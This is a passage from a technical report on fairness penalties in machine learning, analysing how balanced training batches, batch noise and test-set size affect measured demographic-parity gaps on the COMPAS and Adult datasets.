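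This is the best evidence that balancing can help through the fairness term itself, since the prediction task was the same in both conditions. The models also could not have narrowed the gap by making fewer positive predictions, because Beutel and colleagues set each model's threshold so that its overall rate of positive predictions matched the training data.

The comparison has two weaknesses as evidence about balanced batches. First, it tested gender balance with an artificial mix of labels. When the adversary's data included both high and low earners, it had equal numbers of each, although only about a quarter of the people in Adult are high earners. Second, because accuracy fell, the experiment doesn't show whether balancing gave a better trade-off or only made the adversary stronger, which a larger weight on the adversary might also have done.

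Beutel and colleagues also varied the size of the adversary's dataset from 500 to 4,000 people. In most cases, 500 people, or 1.5 percent of the training data, were enough to affect fairness significantly. In the example they plot, those people were all low earners, and half were women. So a fairness term can work with records from relatively few members of the smaller group, at least when training uses each record many times.

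*Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy* (2025) combines balanced batches with a fairness penalty based on HSIC to generate artificial data that is both fair and private. Balancing makes members of the smaller group appear in batches more often, so the privacy guarantee has to account for their higher sampling rate.

Beutel and colleagues' design would also work with the penalties in the 2025 comparison. Each training step would use one batch for the prediction loss and a separate batch for the penalty (DiffDP, HSIC or Prejudice Remover). Each batch could be balanced or not, which would give four versions of each method. If balancing only the penalty's batch reproduced most of the reduction in the test gap, the weight of each group in the prediction loss could not be the main cause.

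## How the make-up of a batch changes the penalty

If balancing works through the fairness term, as Beutel and colleagues' experiment suggests, it could lower the training gap in two ways. A balanced batch gives a less noisy estimate of the difference between the groups, and with HSIC and Prejudice Remover it also makes the penalty stronger at the same weight. A rough calculation suggests that the stronger penalty explains most of the improvement for race in Adult with these two methods. It explains much less elsewhere, and the reduction in noise does not seem to explain the rest.

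### Noise in the batch gap

Suppose a batch has $b_0$ people from one group and $b_1$ from the other, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The difference between the two mean scores in the batch varies around the difference in the whole training set, with variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{b_0}+\frac{1}{b_1}\right)$$

The size of the smaller group affects the bracket most. The bracket is 0.044 for a batch of 256 people split 25 to 231, and 0.016 for one split evenly. If $\sigma$ is 0.25, the even split lowers the standard deviation of the batch gap from 5.3 percentage points to 3.1. Adding more people from the larger group to the uneven batch would help little, because the bracket would never fall below 0.040.

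When the smaller group's share of the data is $p$, balancing divides the variance by $1/(4p(1-p))$. Balanced batches reduce this noise because it depends on how many people the sampler draws from each group, but they don't change the group-size term in Laakom and colleagues' Theorem 1.

With DiffDP, noise can make a training step widen the true gap. At each step, the penalty lowers the scores of whichever group has the higher mean in that batch and raises the other group's scores. The step therefore goes in the wrong direction if chance has reversed the order of the means. The table shows how often this would happen with the benchmark's batch sizes (32 for COMPAS and 1,024 for Adult), assuming that $\sigma$ is 0.25 and the errors follow a bell curve. The arrows go from ordinary to balanced batches.

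| Dataset and attribute | Group counts in an ordinary batch | Standard deviation of the batch gap, in points | Steps in the wrong direction when the true gap is 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, gender | 6 and 26 | 11.3 → 8.8 | 43% → 41% |
| COMPAS, race (less even coding) | 11 and 21 | 9.3 → 8.8 | 41% → 41% |
| Adult, gender | 332 and 692 | 1.7 → 1.6 | 12% → 10% |
| Adult, race | 100 and 924 | 2.6 → 1.6 | 22% → 10% |

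On COMPAS, both kinds of batch are so small that balancing hardly changes how often DiffDP pushes the wrong way. The benefit of balancing is much clearer for race in Adult, but only once the gap is small. DiffDP's gap there was 8.4 points with ordinary batches. With a gap that large, fewer than one batch in 1,000 would push the wrong way, so noise is unlikely to have kept the gap from shrinking further.

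The table uses fixed group counts for ordinary batches, but these counts vary by chance. About 4 percent of ordinary COMPAS batches would contain two women or fewer, and the gap in such a batch is almost meaningless. When this variation is included, balancing reduces the average variance for gender in COMPAS by a factor of 1.9 instead of 1.6.

### Why small batches overstate the gap

Random errors tend to cancel over many training steps, but a consistent error does not. Suppose the true gap is zero, but women come out 10 points higher in half the batches and men come out 10 points higher in the rest. The signed differences correctly average zero, but DiffDP uses their absolute values, which average 10 points.

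Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (2022) prove in *Metrizing Fairness* that, for a broad family of penalties that includes DiffDP, the average batch penalty is never lower than the penalty for the whole population, provided each batch has at least one person from each group. In general it is higher. For a COMPAS model with no gap between women and men, the assumptions in the table imply an average batch gap of 9.0 points with ordinary batches and 7.1 with balanced ones, so balancing reduces the overstatement by about a fifth.

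The size of the error is easiest to see when a penalty squares the difference in means, $d$. Its average over batches is

$$d^2+\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{b_0}+\frac{1}{b_1}\right)$$

For gender in COMPAS with a true gap of 6 points, $d^2$ is 0.0036 and noise adds 0.0128 with ordinary batches, so nearly four-fifths of the average penalty would come from noise. Balancing the batches lowers that share to about two-thirds. For race in Adult, where the batches are much larger, balancing lowers the share from 16 percent to 6 percent.

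Training can also reduce the noise term by making the scores within each group more alike, which lowers $\sigma$. A penalty computed on small batches therefore rewards a model for giving everyone similar scores, even when the groups' means already agree. Similar scores carry less information about individuals, so the model may lose some accuracy without treating the groups any more equally. This effect is strongest for the smaller group, because its variance is divided by the smaller count. Balancing the batches weakens it, which could improve the trade-off between gap and accuracy even if the gap stayed the same.

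### Penalties that work with small batches

Rychener and colleagues also show how to remove the bias for penalties based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a kernel measure of the distance between two groups' score distributions. The squared MMD adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between groups. The ordinary estimate compares each person with everyone in the same group, including themselves. People are perfectly similar to themselves, so this makes the groups look more distinct than they are. The corrected estimate for group $g$ leaves those comparisons out:

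$$\frac{1}{b_g(b_g-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}k(f(x_i),f(x_j))$$

Here $k$ is the kernel, and the sum covers pairs of different people in the group. The formula needs at least two people from each group, so for a fixed dataset, Rychener and colleagues give every batch the same group counts, in the proportions of the full dataset. Every COMPAS batch of 32 would then have, say, six women and 26 men. This doesn't change either group's weight in the prediction loss.

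The experiments on the correction used a dataset about drug use, with 1,413 training and 472 test records. Each experiment trained a small neural network for 500 passes through the data and was repeated ten times. Unfairness was measured as the largest difference between the groups' positive rates at any threshold. Without a penalty, it was about 20 percentage points whatever the batch size. The uncorrected penalty made it much lower, but both accuracy and unfairness depended heavily on batch size. With the corrected penalty, accuracy was high and unfairness low, almost regardless of batch size.

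A second experiment, on artificial regression data, shows the bias more directly. Without the correction, the combined prediction loss and penalty levelled off at a relatively high value after about 500 examples with batches of four, but was still falling after 4,000 examples with batches of 50. With the correction, batches of four improved faster than batches of 50 and reached a better final result. Rychener and colleagues did not balance the groups in either experiment, so the correction alone made small batches usable.

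Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021), in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, solve the problem differently. Their method, FERMI, uses a penalty similar to mutual information and rewrites it as a maximum over a small table of auxiliary numbers. With those numbers held fixed, the penalty is a simple average over people, so even a batch of one person gives an unbiased estimate. The program adjusts the auxiliary numbers slightly at every step, so they reflect many batches. It calculates the groups' shares once, from the full training set.

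Lowy and colleagues trained logistic regression models on Adult, with gender as the sensitive attribute and batches of 1 to 64 people. They compared FERMI with three other penalty methods and with a naive baseline that replaces a random share of the predictions with "no". At a batch size of one, none of the other three beat the naive baseline. FERMI's trade-off between accuracy and fairness was almost the same with batches of four as with the whole training set at every step.

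Lowy and colleagues also deleted 90 percent of the gender labels at random, leaving about 3,000. FERMI's trade-off became only slightly worse, while the other methods barely beat the naive baseline. A shortage of people from one group in a batch therefore causes trouble for penalties that recalculate the whole gap from each batch, as DiffDP, HSIC and Prejudice Remover do, but it is not a fundamental obstacle.

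In *Dr. FERMI*, Baharlouei and Razaviyayn (2023) say that FERMI's penalty has a convergent small-batch algorithm and that penalties based on mutual information or MMD lack one. This overlooks an earlier correction for MMD by Rychener and colleagues, which guarantees convergence if the learning rates are suitable. HSIC is closely related to MMD, so a similar correction should work for it.

### How large a batch needs to be

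For penalties without a correction, the simplest remedy is a larger batch. Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023) tested how large it needs to be in *FAIRRET*, a software library of fairness penalties. Using one unfair model of US incomes, they divided the 39,133 test records into batches and averaged a demographic-parity penalty over them. Small batches overstated the penalty, but with about 1,024 or more people per batch, the average closely matched the value for the whole test set. They used batches of 4,096 in their main experiments to be safe.

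That threshold comes from a model with a large gap, and a fairer model needs larger batches. Under the bell-curve assumption, a batch overstates the absolute gap by less than 1 percent if the noise is at most half the true gap. With $\sigma$ at 0.25, this requires the following batch sizes.

| True gap | Balanced batch | Ordinary batch, smaller group 10% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 100 | about 280 |
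| 5 points | 400 | about 1,130 |
| 2 points | 2,500 | about 7,100 |

Balancing cuts the required batch size by a factor of 2.8 in every row. But if a model's gap falls from 10 points to 2 during training, the required size grows 25-fold. A COMPAS batch of 32, whether balanced or not, is too small for any of these gaps.

Experiments that retrain a model at several batch sizes give less clear results. In *FairNVT*, Tang, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on photographs of celebrities, using a penalty on the difference in mean scores along with other fairness measures. The table shows their results for two tasks, one in which the groups made up 57 and 43 percent of the data and one in which they made up 77 and 23 percent.

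| Task and sensitive attribute | Batch size | Accuracy | Demographic-parity gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, gender | 256 | 93.1% | 9.1 |
| Smiling, gender | 128 | 93.1% | 9.8 |
| Smiling, gender | 64 | 92.6% | 8.5 |
| Big nose, age | 256 | 83.4% | 22.9 |
| Big nose, age | 128 | 82.0% | 12.3 |
| Big nose, age | 64 | 81.5% | 14.8 |

Batch size made little difference when the groups were similar in size. With the less even split, smaller batches led to a much smaller gap but lower accuracy. Tang and colleagues suggest that the gap shrank because the predictions moved closer to random guessing. However, balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the two true labels, hardly changed, at 71.5, 70.7 and 71.3 percent for the three batch sizes. The gap may also have shrunk because of the reward for giving everyone similar scores.

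Chance could also explain the difference between batch sizes. When Tang and colleagues tested how much the results for the second task varied with the random noise their method adds to predictions, they reported an average gap of 15.8 points, compared with 22.9 elsewhere in the paper, at similar accuracy. Given that 7-point discrepancy, the difference between batch sizes is weak evidence that batch size affects the gap.

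*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* reports inconsistent results for batch size, but they come from tuning ERM, which has no fairness penalty, so they are not evidence about noise in a penalty. None of these experiments varied batch size and group balance together.

### A stronger penalty at the same weight

Balancing also changes the size of some penalties even when the model's scores stay the same. The derivation below is original to this report and starts from the standard formulas for the three penalties.

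Take HSIC with linear kernels, which is the squared covariance between score and group. Code the smaller group as 1 and the larger as 0, and let $p$ be the smaller group's share of the batch. The average of score times group is $pm_1$. The average score is $pm_1+(1-p)m_0$ and the average group code is $p$. The covariance is therefore

$$pm_1-p\left[pm_1+(1-p)m_0\right]=p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)$$

and with $d=m_1-m_0$,

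$$R_{\text{HSIC}}\approx\left[p(1-p)\right]^2d^2$$

The approximation omits a factor that depends only on batch size. For other kernels, the same calculation replaces $d^2$ with a constant times the squared MMD between the two groups' scores. The factor $[p(1-p)]^2$ stays the same, as long as the kernel settings are fixed across batches.

For Prejudice Remover, each group's mean differs from the overall mean $m$ by an amount that depends on the group shares. The smaller group's mean is $(1-p)d$ above it, and the larger group's is $pd$ below it. When the gap is small, each group's term in the mutual information is close to its share times its squared distance from $m$, divided by $2m(1-m)$. Adding the two terms gives

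$$R_{\text{PR}}\approx\frac{p(1-p)^2d^2+(1-p)p^2d^2}{2m(1-m)}=\frac{p(1-p)\,d^2}{2m(1-m)}$$

The approximation is good even for fairly large gaps. For two equal groups with mean scores of 0.3 and 0.5, it gives 0.0208, compared with an exact value of about 0.021. DiffDP is $|d|$, with no factor for group shares.

The quantity $p(1-p)$ is largest, at one quarter, when the groups are equal. Balancing therefore multiplies Prejudice Remover by about $1/(4p(1-p))$ and HSIC by the square of that number. For gender in COMPAS, where $p$ is 0.19, $p(1-p)$ rises from 0.154 to 0.25. Prejudice Remover becomes 1.6 times as large and HSIC 2.6 times as large. For gender in Adult, HSIC becomes 1.3 times as large, and for race in Adult, 8 times. (Balancing also shifts the overall mean $m$ slightly, which changes Prejudice Remover a little more.)

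For race in the Adult dataset, an HSIC penalty with a weight of 100 in balanced batches is roughly as strong as one with a weight of 800 in ordinary batches.

These factors should apply to the Fair Fairness Benchmark's penalties if its code follows the standard formulas. Buyl and colleagues, who reused that code, describe the two penalties in the same terms, as HSIC and mutual information between predicted probabilities and the sensitive attribute. Their description leaves some details open. If the code adjusted the kernel width to each batch, for example, HSIC's factor would be different.

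### Does extra strength explain the results?

A simple model turns these factors into predicted gaps. Suppose that moving the gap away from its unpenalized value, $d^*$, raises the prediction loss in proportion to the square of the distance, and that the penalty is proportional to $d^2$. Training then minimizes

$$a(d-d^*)^2+c\,d^2$$

which gives $d=d^*/(1+c/a)$. For HSIC and gender in COMPAS, the gap was 9.8 points with ordinary batches and about 13.4 with no penalty, so $c/a$ is 0.37. Multiplying it by 2.6 gives 0.97 and a predicted gap of 6.8 points.

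The next table applies this to all eight cases with HSIC or Prejudice Remover, assuming that Laakom and colleagues used the same penalty weight for both kinds of batch. The predictions are rough because the unpenalized gaps come from the benchmark's models, which had different training sets. Gaps are in percentage points. Where two figures appear, they are for the two possible codings of race.

| Dataset, attribute and penalty | Factor by which balancing strengthens the penalty | Gap, ordinary batches | Predicted gap, balanced batches | Actual gap, balanced batches |
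|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, gender, HSIC | 2.6 | 9.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| COMPAS, race, HSIC | 1.1 or 1.2 | 5.5 | 5.2 or 4.7 | 1.6 |
| Adult, gender, HSIC | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Adult, race, HSIC | 8.0 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| COMPAS, gender, Prejudice Remover | 1.6 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 12.6 |
| COMPAS, race, Prejudice Remover | 1.04 or 1.11 | 15.1 | 15.0 or 14.9 | 14.2 |
| Adult, gender, Prejudice Remover | 1.1 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
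| Adult, race, Prejudice Remover | 2.8 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

The predictions come closest for race in Adult, the most uneven split, where a stronger penalty would account for about 85 percent of HSIC's improvement and 70 percent of Prejudice Remover's. This explanation also fits Prejudice Remover's failure on COMPAS, because the penalty there is so small that it would remain negligible even at 1.6 times the size.

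For gender in COMPAS, a stronger penalty would account for only a third of HSIC's improvement. HSIC's penalty grew by a factor of 2.6, while its gap fell by a factor of 12. The rough values for the unpenalized gap $d^*$ do not explain the shortfall, because in the model the gap never falls by a larger factor than the penalty grows, whatever the value of $d^*$.

The group shares do not strengthen DiffDP, so balancing could improve results through the penalty only by reducing noise. When the gap is small compared with the noise, steps in the wrong direction cancel most of those in the right direction, and the average push is proportional to the gap divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Balancing would then strengthen the push by a factor of about 1.3 for gender in COMPAS, or 1.4 allowing for varying group counts, whereas DiffDP's actual gap fell by a factor of 8.7.

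The result for race in COMPAS is the hardest to explain. The groups are already similar in size, so balancing barely changes the noise, the strength of any penalty, or the weight of each group in the prediction loss. Yet the gap fell by a factor of 3.4 for both DiffDP and HSIC. The two sets of runs may have differed in something besides group counts, such as the penalty weight, the batch size or the number of training steps. Or a small change may have led the models to give nearly everyone the same score, which would remove the gap and most of the accuracy. The settings and accuracy figures for those runs would help to distinguish between these explanations.

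### Retuning the penalty weight

Balancing can strengthen a penalty, so a fair comparison has to retune the penalty's weight. In Tang and colleagues' results on the smiling task, raising the weight of the penalty on mean scores from 0.3 to 1 without changing the sampling lowered the gap from 9.1 points to 5.7 and accuracy from 93.1 to 92.1 percent.

Using the same list of weights for both kinds of batch does not give them the same range of effective penalties. For race in Adult, the benchmark's HSIC weights of 50 to 1,000 with balanced batches would correspond to weights of about 400 to 8,000 with ordinary ones, so the two sets of runs would overlap only at the top of the ordinary range. The balanced runs would need weights of about 6 to 125 to match the ordinary ones.

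Dividing the weight by the calculated factor would be a reasonable starting point, but it corrects only for the strength of the penalty. Balancing also changes the noise and the prediction loss, and may change the best learning rate. The 2026 image benchmark warns that fixing such settings across methods and datasets can bias comparisons, and it tunes them separately for each method.

Each kind of batch can be tested with many penalty weights and its accuracy plotted against the demographic-parity gap. Comparing the resulting curves avoids having to find one correct weight. Balancing the batches is better than increasing the weight only if it gives higher accuracy at the same gap.

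Rychener and colleagues compared methods this way, using 25 weights from 0.00001 to 10 and averaging over ten repetitions. They summarized each curve by the area under it, with a larger area being better. On the drug data, their corrected penalty scored 0.823, while a method that used the whole training set at every step scored 0.825 and one with uncorrected batch penalties scored 0.786. The three methods used different penalties, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the correction. Lowy and colleagues' naive baseline would be a useful addition to such plots.

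Curves for three kinds of batch would also help to show why balancing works:

- ordinary random batches;
- batches with fixed group counts in the data's own proportions;
- balanced batches in which each person's prediction error is weighted to restore the groups' natural shares.

For gender in COMPAS, the weights in the balanced batches would be 0.38 for women and 1.62 for men. The prediction task would then be the same, on average, in all three versions. Comparing random with fixed-count batches would show the effect of chance variation in the group counts, and comparing fixed-count with balanced batches would show the effect of giving the penalty more people from the smaller group. Running all three versions with 25 weights, three penalties, both attributes on both datasets and ten repetitions would take 9,000 training runs, about 7 percent as many as the original comparison.

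## How far the measured test gaps can be trusted

Repeating the experiment would require test sets large enough to measure small gaps. Even a model with no gap in the wider population will usually show one on a test set, because of who happens to be sampled. With 2,500 people in a COMPAS test set, chance alone produces an average gender gap of about 2 percentage points in yes/no predictions. The smallest gaps Laakom and colleagues report for balanced batches on COMPAS are between 0.3 and 0.8 points.

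### The gap that chance produces

The formula for noise in a training batch also applies to a test set. Take a model that predicts "yes" for the same share $r$ of women and men in the population, and test it on $n_0$ women and $n_1$ men. Yes/no predictions have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{r(1-r)}$ within each group, so the difference between the two positive rates has a standard deviation of

$$s=\sqrt{r(1-r)\left(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\right)}$$

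The measured gap is the absolute value of this difference. When errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, their average absolute value is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, times their standard deviation:

$$\text{average chance gap}\approx 0.80\,s$$

A COMPAS test set of 250 people has about 48 women and 202 men. If half of each group gets a "yes", $s$ is 0.080 and the average chance gap is 0.064, or 6.4 points. With 2,500 people, about 476 of them women, the average chance gap falls to 2.0 points. Adding more men would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would only reduce it to 1.8 points.

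This floor is slightly too high for a model that has no gap across all 6,172 COMPAS records, because a test set of 2,500 includes two-fifths of them. The average gap measured on such test sets would be about 1.6 points, still five times the smallest reported gap.

On COMPAS, chance alone would produce an average race gap of 1.6 or 1.7 points with 2,500 people, depending on how race is coded. On Adult, if a model predicts a high income for 20 percent of people, chance alone would produce an average gap of 0.5 points for gender and 0.8 for race with 20,000 test records. With 7,500 records, the race figure rises to 1.2. Prejudice Remover's race gap with balanced batches fell from 1.1 points with 7,500 records to 0.6 with 20,000, but this apparent improvement may only reflect more precise measurement.

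### Three explanations for gaps below the floor

One possibility is that the tables compare mean scores rather than positive rates. The formula for the floor would then use the standard deviation of scores within each group, $\sigma$, in place of $\sqrt{r(1-r)}$. Yes/no predictions with a 50 percent positive rate have a standard deviation of 0.5. Scores clustered around 0.5 have a much smaller standard deviation, so chance produces smaller gaps.

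Solving the formula for the spread gives the largest spread consistent with a reported gap. The table shows this maximum for DiffDP with balanced batches and gender in COMPAS. Any real difference between women and men would make the true spread smaller than this maximum.

| People in test set | Women and men | Average chance gap in yes/no predictions, in points | Reported gap, in points | Largest consistent spread of scores |
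|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 48 and 202 | 6.4 | 4.2 | 0.33 |
| 500 | 95 and 405 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 190 and 810 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| 1,500 | 286 and 1,214 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 381 and 1,619 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| 2,500 | 476 and 2,024 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.07 |

The unpenalized COMPAS models that Han and colleagues trained rank a random recidivist above a random non-recidivist about 73 percent of the time. If a calibrated model ranked people equally well, its scores would have a spread of roughly 0.2. With 2,500 test records, chance alone would then produce an average gap of 0.8 points between men's and women's mean scores, the same gap that HSIC achieved with balanced batches. HSIC's result is therefore plausible for a useful model with no real gender gap. DiffDP's result of 0.3 points requires scores that are much closer together.

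Closely packed scores can still be useful. Moving every score seven-eighths of the way toward 0.5 would reduce a mean-score gap of 2.6 points to 0.3 without changing any yes/no decision at a threshold of 0.5. If something like this happened, the ninefold reduction for DiffDP is weak evidence of how the model would treat people once someone applied a threshold.

The tables might instead compare yes/no predictions from models that give nearly everyone the same answer. A model would have to predict "yes" for about 0.5 percent or 99.5 percent of defendants to reduce the chance gap to 0.3 points. The chance gap would also average 0.3 points if about one run in seven produced varied predictions and the rest gave every defendant the same prediction. Accuracy would be barely better than the 54 percent from predicting "no" for everyone, so the accuracy plots for gender in COMPAS should show whether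 this happened.

Third, the analysis may have averaged signed gaps before taking the absolute value. Averaging over 1,050 runs could cancel out most of the chance variation.

Laakom and colleagues define the gap with mean scores, which favors the first explanation. They also take its absolute value for each model and dataset before averaging, which counts against the third. But they follow the benchmark's protocol, and Han and colleagues define demographic parity with thresholded predictions, as in the second explanation. No code for the 2025 experiment appears to be public, so the choice between the first two explanations remains open.

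The smallest gaps come from models whose predictions vary little from person to person. Noise in the penalty rewards a model for giving everyone similar scores, and balancing weakens that reward, so balanced runs would be expected to produce more varied predictions. They could still produce less varied ones if they used a stronger penalty. Whatever the cause, a smaller spread lowers the measured gap even if fairness in the population stays the same. If two models had no real gap in mean scores but had spreads of 0.25 and 0.05, their average measured gaps on the 2,500-person test set would be 1.0 and 0.2 points.

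### The effect of adding 2 to each group's size

The 2 that the paper's definition adds to each group's size is another small source of error. If both groups have a true mean of $m$, the definition gives a gap of

$$m\left(\frac{2}{n_0+2}-\frac{2}{n_1+2}\right)$$

where group 0 is the smaller one. With 250 people and a mean score of 0.45, this is about 0.014, or 1.4 points. At 2,500 people the artifact shrinks to 0.14 points, which is still almost half of DiffDP's smallest reported gap.

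Laakom and colleagues do not state whether their tables use this formula. Two equations in their appendix leave out the 2, so even the paper's theory is inconsistent. Readers cannot tell from the results either, because at 250 people, where the artifact is largest, every reported gap is well above 1.4 points, and at 2,500 people the artifact is small enough to fit within 0.3 points.

### Correcting the upward bias

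Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) prove in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that several common summaries of differences between groups are too large on average, and the chance floor is an example of this problem. They focus on comparisons among many groups, but the same reasoning applies to two.

The bias matters most when the real gap is small. Suppose balancing reduces a model's real gender gap from 2 points to zero, and half of the predictions are positive. On the 2,500-person COMPAS test set, the average measured gap would fall only from 2.6 points to 2.0, so measurement error would hide most of the improvement. If the spread of predictions stays the same, the bias makes balanced batches look less effective than they are. A large gap, such as HSIC's 9.8 points with ordinary batches, is almost unaffected.

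For the variance between groups, the average error has a simple form that one can subtract. Slides in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) trace this correction to work by the statistician William Cochran in 1954. With two groups whose measured positive rates are $r_0$ and $r_1$, it amounts to estimating the squared gap as

$$\hat d^{\,2}=(r_0-r_1)^2-\frac{r_0(1-r_0)}{n_0-1}-\frac{r_1(1-r_1)}{n_1-1}$$

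On a 250-person COMPAS test set with positive rates near 50 percent, the correction reduces a measured gap of 10 points to about 6. For a measured gap of 5 points, $\hat d^{\,2}$ is negative, which means that chance could easily account for the whole gap. The slides follow the convention of replacing negative values with zero, but doing so in every run would bring back some of the upward bias. It would be better to average $\hat d^{\,2}$ over all the runs, including the negative values, and then take the square root.

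Resampling the test set does not remove the bias. In a bootstrap, an analyst draws many new test sets from the original, with replacement, and measures how much the result varies. Each new set keeps the chance differences of the original and adds its own. If the real gap is zero, the average squared gap in these resamples is about twice that in the original sample. Lum and colleagues show that the resulting intervals can miss the true disparity far more often than they should, and that even a corrected estimator gives values that are too high on bootstrap samples. Their "double-corrected" estimator subtracts the error from both the original sampling and the resampling.

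In an example with the Adult dataset, differences between groups were statistically significant under the standard measures but not after correction. Part of the problem was that some groups were small. Some combinations of race and gender in Adult have fewer than 50 members, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band have only one.

### Why 1,050 runs are not 1,050 independent tests

The COMPAS averages are less precise than the number of runs suggests, because all 1,050 runs behind each result draw on the same 6,172 people, of whom only 1,175 are women. At 2,500 records, each person appears in the test set of about 425 runs. If the runs were independent, the average chance gap in yes/no predictions at that size would have a standard error of only about 0.05 points.

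The 21 draws of 5,000 records are only slightly more independent than repeated splits of a single draw, because each draw includes 81 percent of the dataset. Two test sets of 2,500 records share about 1,010 records if they come from different draws and about 1,250 if they come from the same draw. With 250 training records, the draws are much closer to independent, because test sets from different draws share only about ten records, compared with 125 for test sets from the same draw.

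If every pair of runs has a correlation of $\rho$, then $R$ runs are worth

$$\frac{R}{1+(R-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. A correlation of 0.01 would reduce 1,050 runs to the equivalent of 91, and a correlation of 0.1 would reduce them to ten. The actual correlation is unknown, and it may differ between penalties.

More runs also cannot correct for anything unusual about the dataset as a whole. For a fixed model with a 50 percent positive rate, a gender gap measured on 1,175 women and 4,997 men estimates the gap in the wider population with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

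If ordinary and balanced batches used the same splits, the useful measure of uncertainty is how much the difference between their test gaps varies across those splits. Laakom and colleagues describe calculating standard deviations across the 21 draws, but at the largest sizes these would understate how much results would vary with new data.

### Random seeds and the order of the data

Two models trained on the same people can also differ, because a random seed sets the network's starting parameters and the order in which it processes examples. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) compared such sources of randomness and found that data order had the dominant effect on fairness. The paper attributes this to predictions being less certain for underrepresented groups, so small changes in the model can more easily reverse them.

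The examples in the last few updates mattered especially, and the researchers could steer the model's accuracy for each group by choosing their make-up. A balanced run always ends on batches that are half women, while an ordinary COMPAS run ends on batches with about six women in 32. Some of the effect of balancing could therefore come from the final batches rather than from balance throughout training. The benchmark's schedule should limit this, since the learning rate in the last 50 steps is a hundredth of its starting value. Switching from ordinary to balanced batches only for those steps would be an easy way to check how much the final batches matter.

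Existing figures do not show how much of the variation in the COMPAS gap comes from the seed. Han and colleagues changed both the split and the seed in each of their ten trials, and the gender gap of their unpenalized models had a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Choosing different people for a 2,500-person test set would alone produce about that much variation. Isolating the seed's effect would require training several models with different seeds on each split.

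Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, offer a workable design. They repeated each experiment with eight sets of newly generated data and models, and trained their measuring tool with eight seeds on each set. They averaged over the seeds before calculating a confidence interval from the eight averages, so the 64 runs did not count as 64 independent results. Because their data were synthetic, each repetition could use new examples, which is impossible with 6,172 COMPAS records.

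### How many people a gap estimate needs

In the same study, Goyal and colleagues tested how well an auditor could estimate a model's demographic-parity gap from a limited number of queries. They trained 1,650 small classifiers with a wide range of gaps, then trained a second network, called a probe, to estimate a classifier's gap from its answers to 4, 10, 50 or 100 queries, half from each group. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Access to the classifier's internal layers cut it by only 1 to 3 points.

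The study does not give a minimum number of queries, but the formula for $s$ gives one for the simplest method, comparing the two groups' positive rates directly. With 100 queries split evenly between the groups and a positive rate of 50 percent, a classifier with no true gap would show a measured gap of 8 points on average. The next table gives the number of people needed for each 95 percent margin of error.

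| Margin of error, in points | Equal groups | COMPAS gender ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 1,500 | about 2,500 |
| 2 | about 9,600 | about 15,600 |
| 1 | about 38,400 | about 62,300 |

A probe can do better than this with few queries because it has learned from more than a thousand similar classifiers, but that advantage may not carry over to a network trained on court records. The reference values in the audit study also contain some error. Goyal and colleagues measured each classifier's gap on 10,000 examples, about 2,000 of them from the smaller group, so sampling error would give a classifier with no gap and a 50 percent positive rate a reference value of about 1 point.

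A test set with COMPAS's gender ratio would need about 115,000 people for the average gap produced by chance alone in yes/no predictions to fall to 0.3 points, but COMPAS has only 6,172. That is enough to show that a 10-point gap has become small, but not to distinguish a real gap of 0.3 points from zero.

### COMPAS and Adult as test data

Size is only one objection to these datasets. In *Exploration of Potential New Benchmark for Fairness Evaluation in Europe*, Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues (2024) describe an emerging consensus that researchers should avoid using Adult and COMPAS as benchmarks without justification. Adult's records are old, and critics have found noise in the popular datasets. Legast and colleagues also cite *It's COMPASlicated*, a 2021 paper by Bao and colleagues, on bias in the COMPAS labels.

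COMPAS labels record new arrests, so they reflect where and whom the police arrest as well as who commits crimes. The demographic-parity gap is calculated without the labels, so this problem does not make the measured gaps wrong, but it does affect the accuracy figures weighed against them. If arrests overstate one group's reoffending, some of the accuracy apparently lost to a fairness penalty was accuracy in predicting arrests rather than reoffending.

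Legast and colleagues also tested whether results carry over between datasets. They trained classifiers with an algorithm that enforces a minimum ratio between the groups' positive rates, and raised that minimum in steps from 0 to 1. On Adult, fairness between women and men generally improved. On COMPAS, it got worse over much of the range and improved only at the strictest settings, where accuracy dropped significantly. Since a method's effect can vary this much between datasets, two datasets are a narrow basis for a general claim about balanced batches.

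A replacement dataset is hard to find. Of more than 200 datasets in a search engine for fairness research, only one met the criteria for open, reasonably recent European data, a set of 649 records on Portuguese school students. Models trained on it were already close to parity between girls and boys, which leaves little for a fairness method to correct. The dataset is also far too small to measure the remaining gap precisely.

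Larger US datasets are available from *Retiring Adult*, by Ding and colleagues, which introduced a set of prediction tasks based on the American Community Survey. Han and colleagues include several of these tasks in their benchmark. On the income task, which has 195,665 records, unpenalized models had gaps of 9.1 points for gender and 9.8 for race, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4 across trials. Han and colleagues also rate Adult and COMPAS as suitable for fairness tests because their gaps are large and appear consistently, but that rating doesn't cover whether the datasets can measure precisely the small gap that remains after a method has removed most of it.

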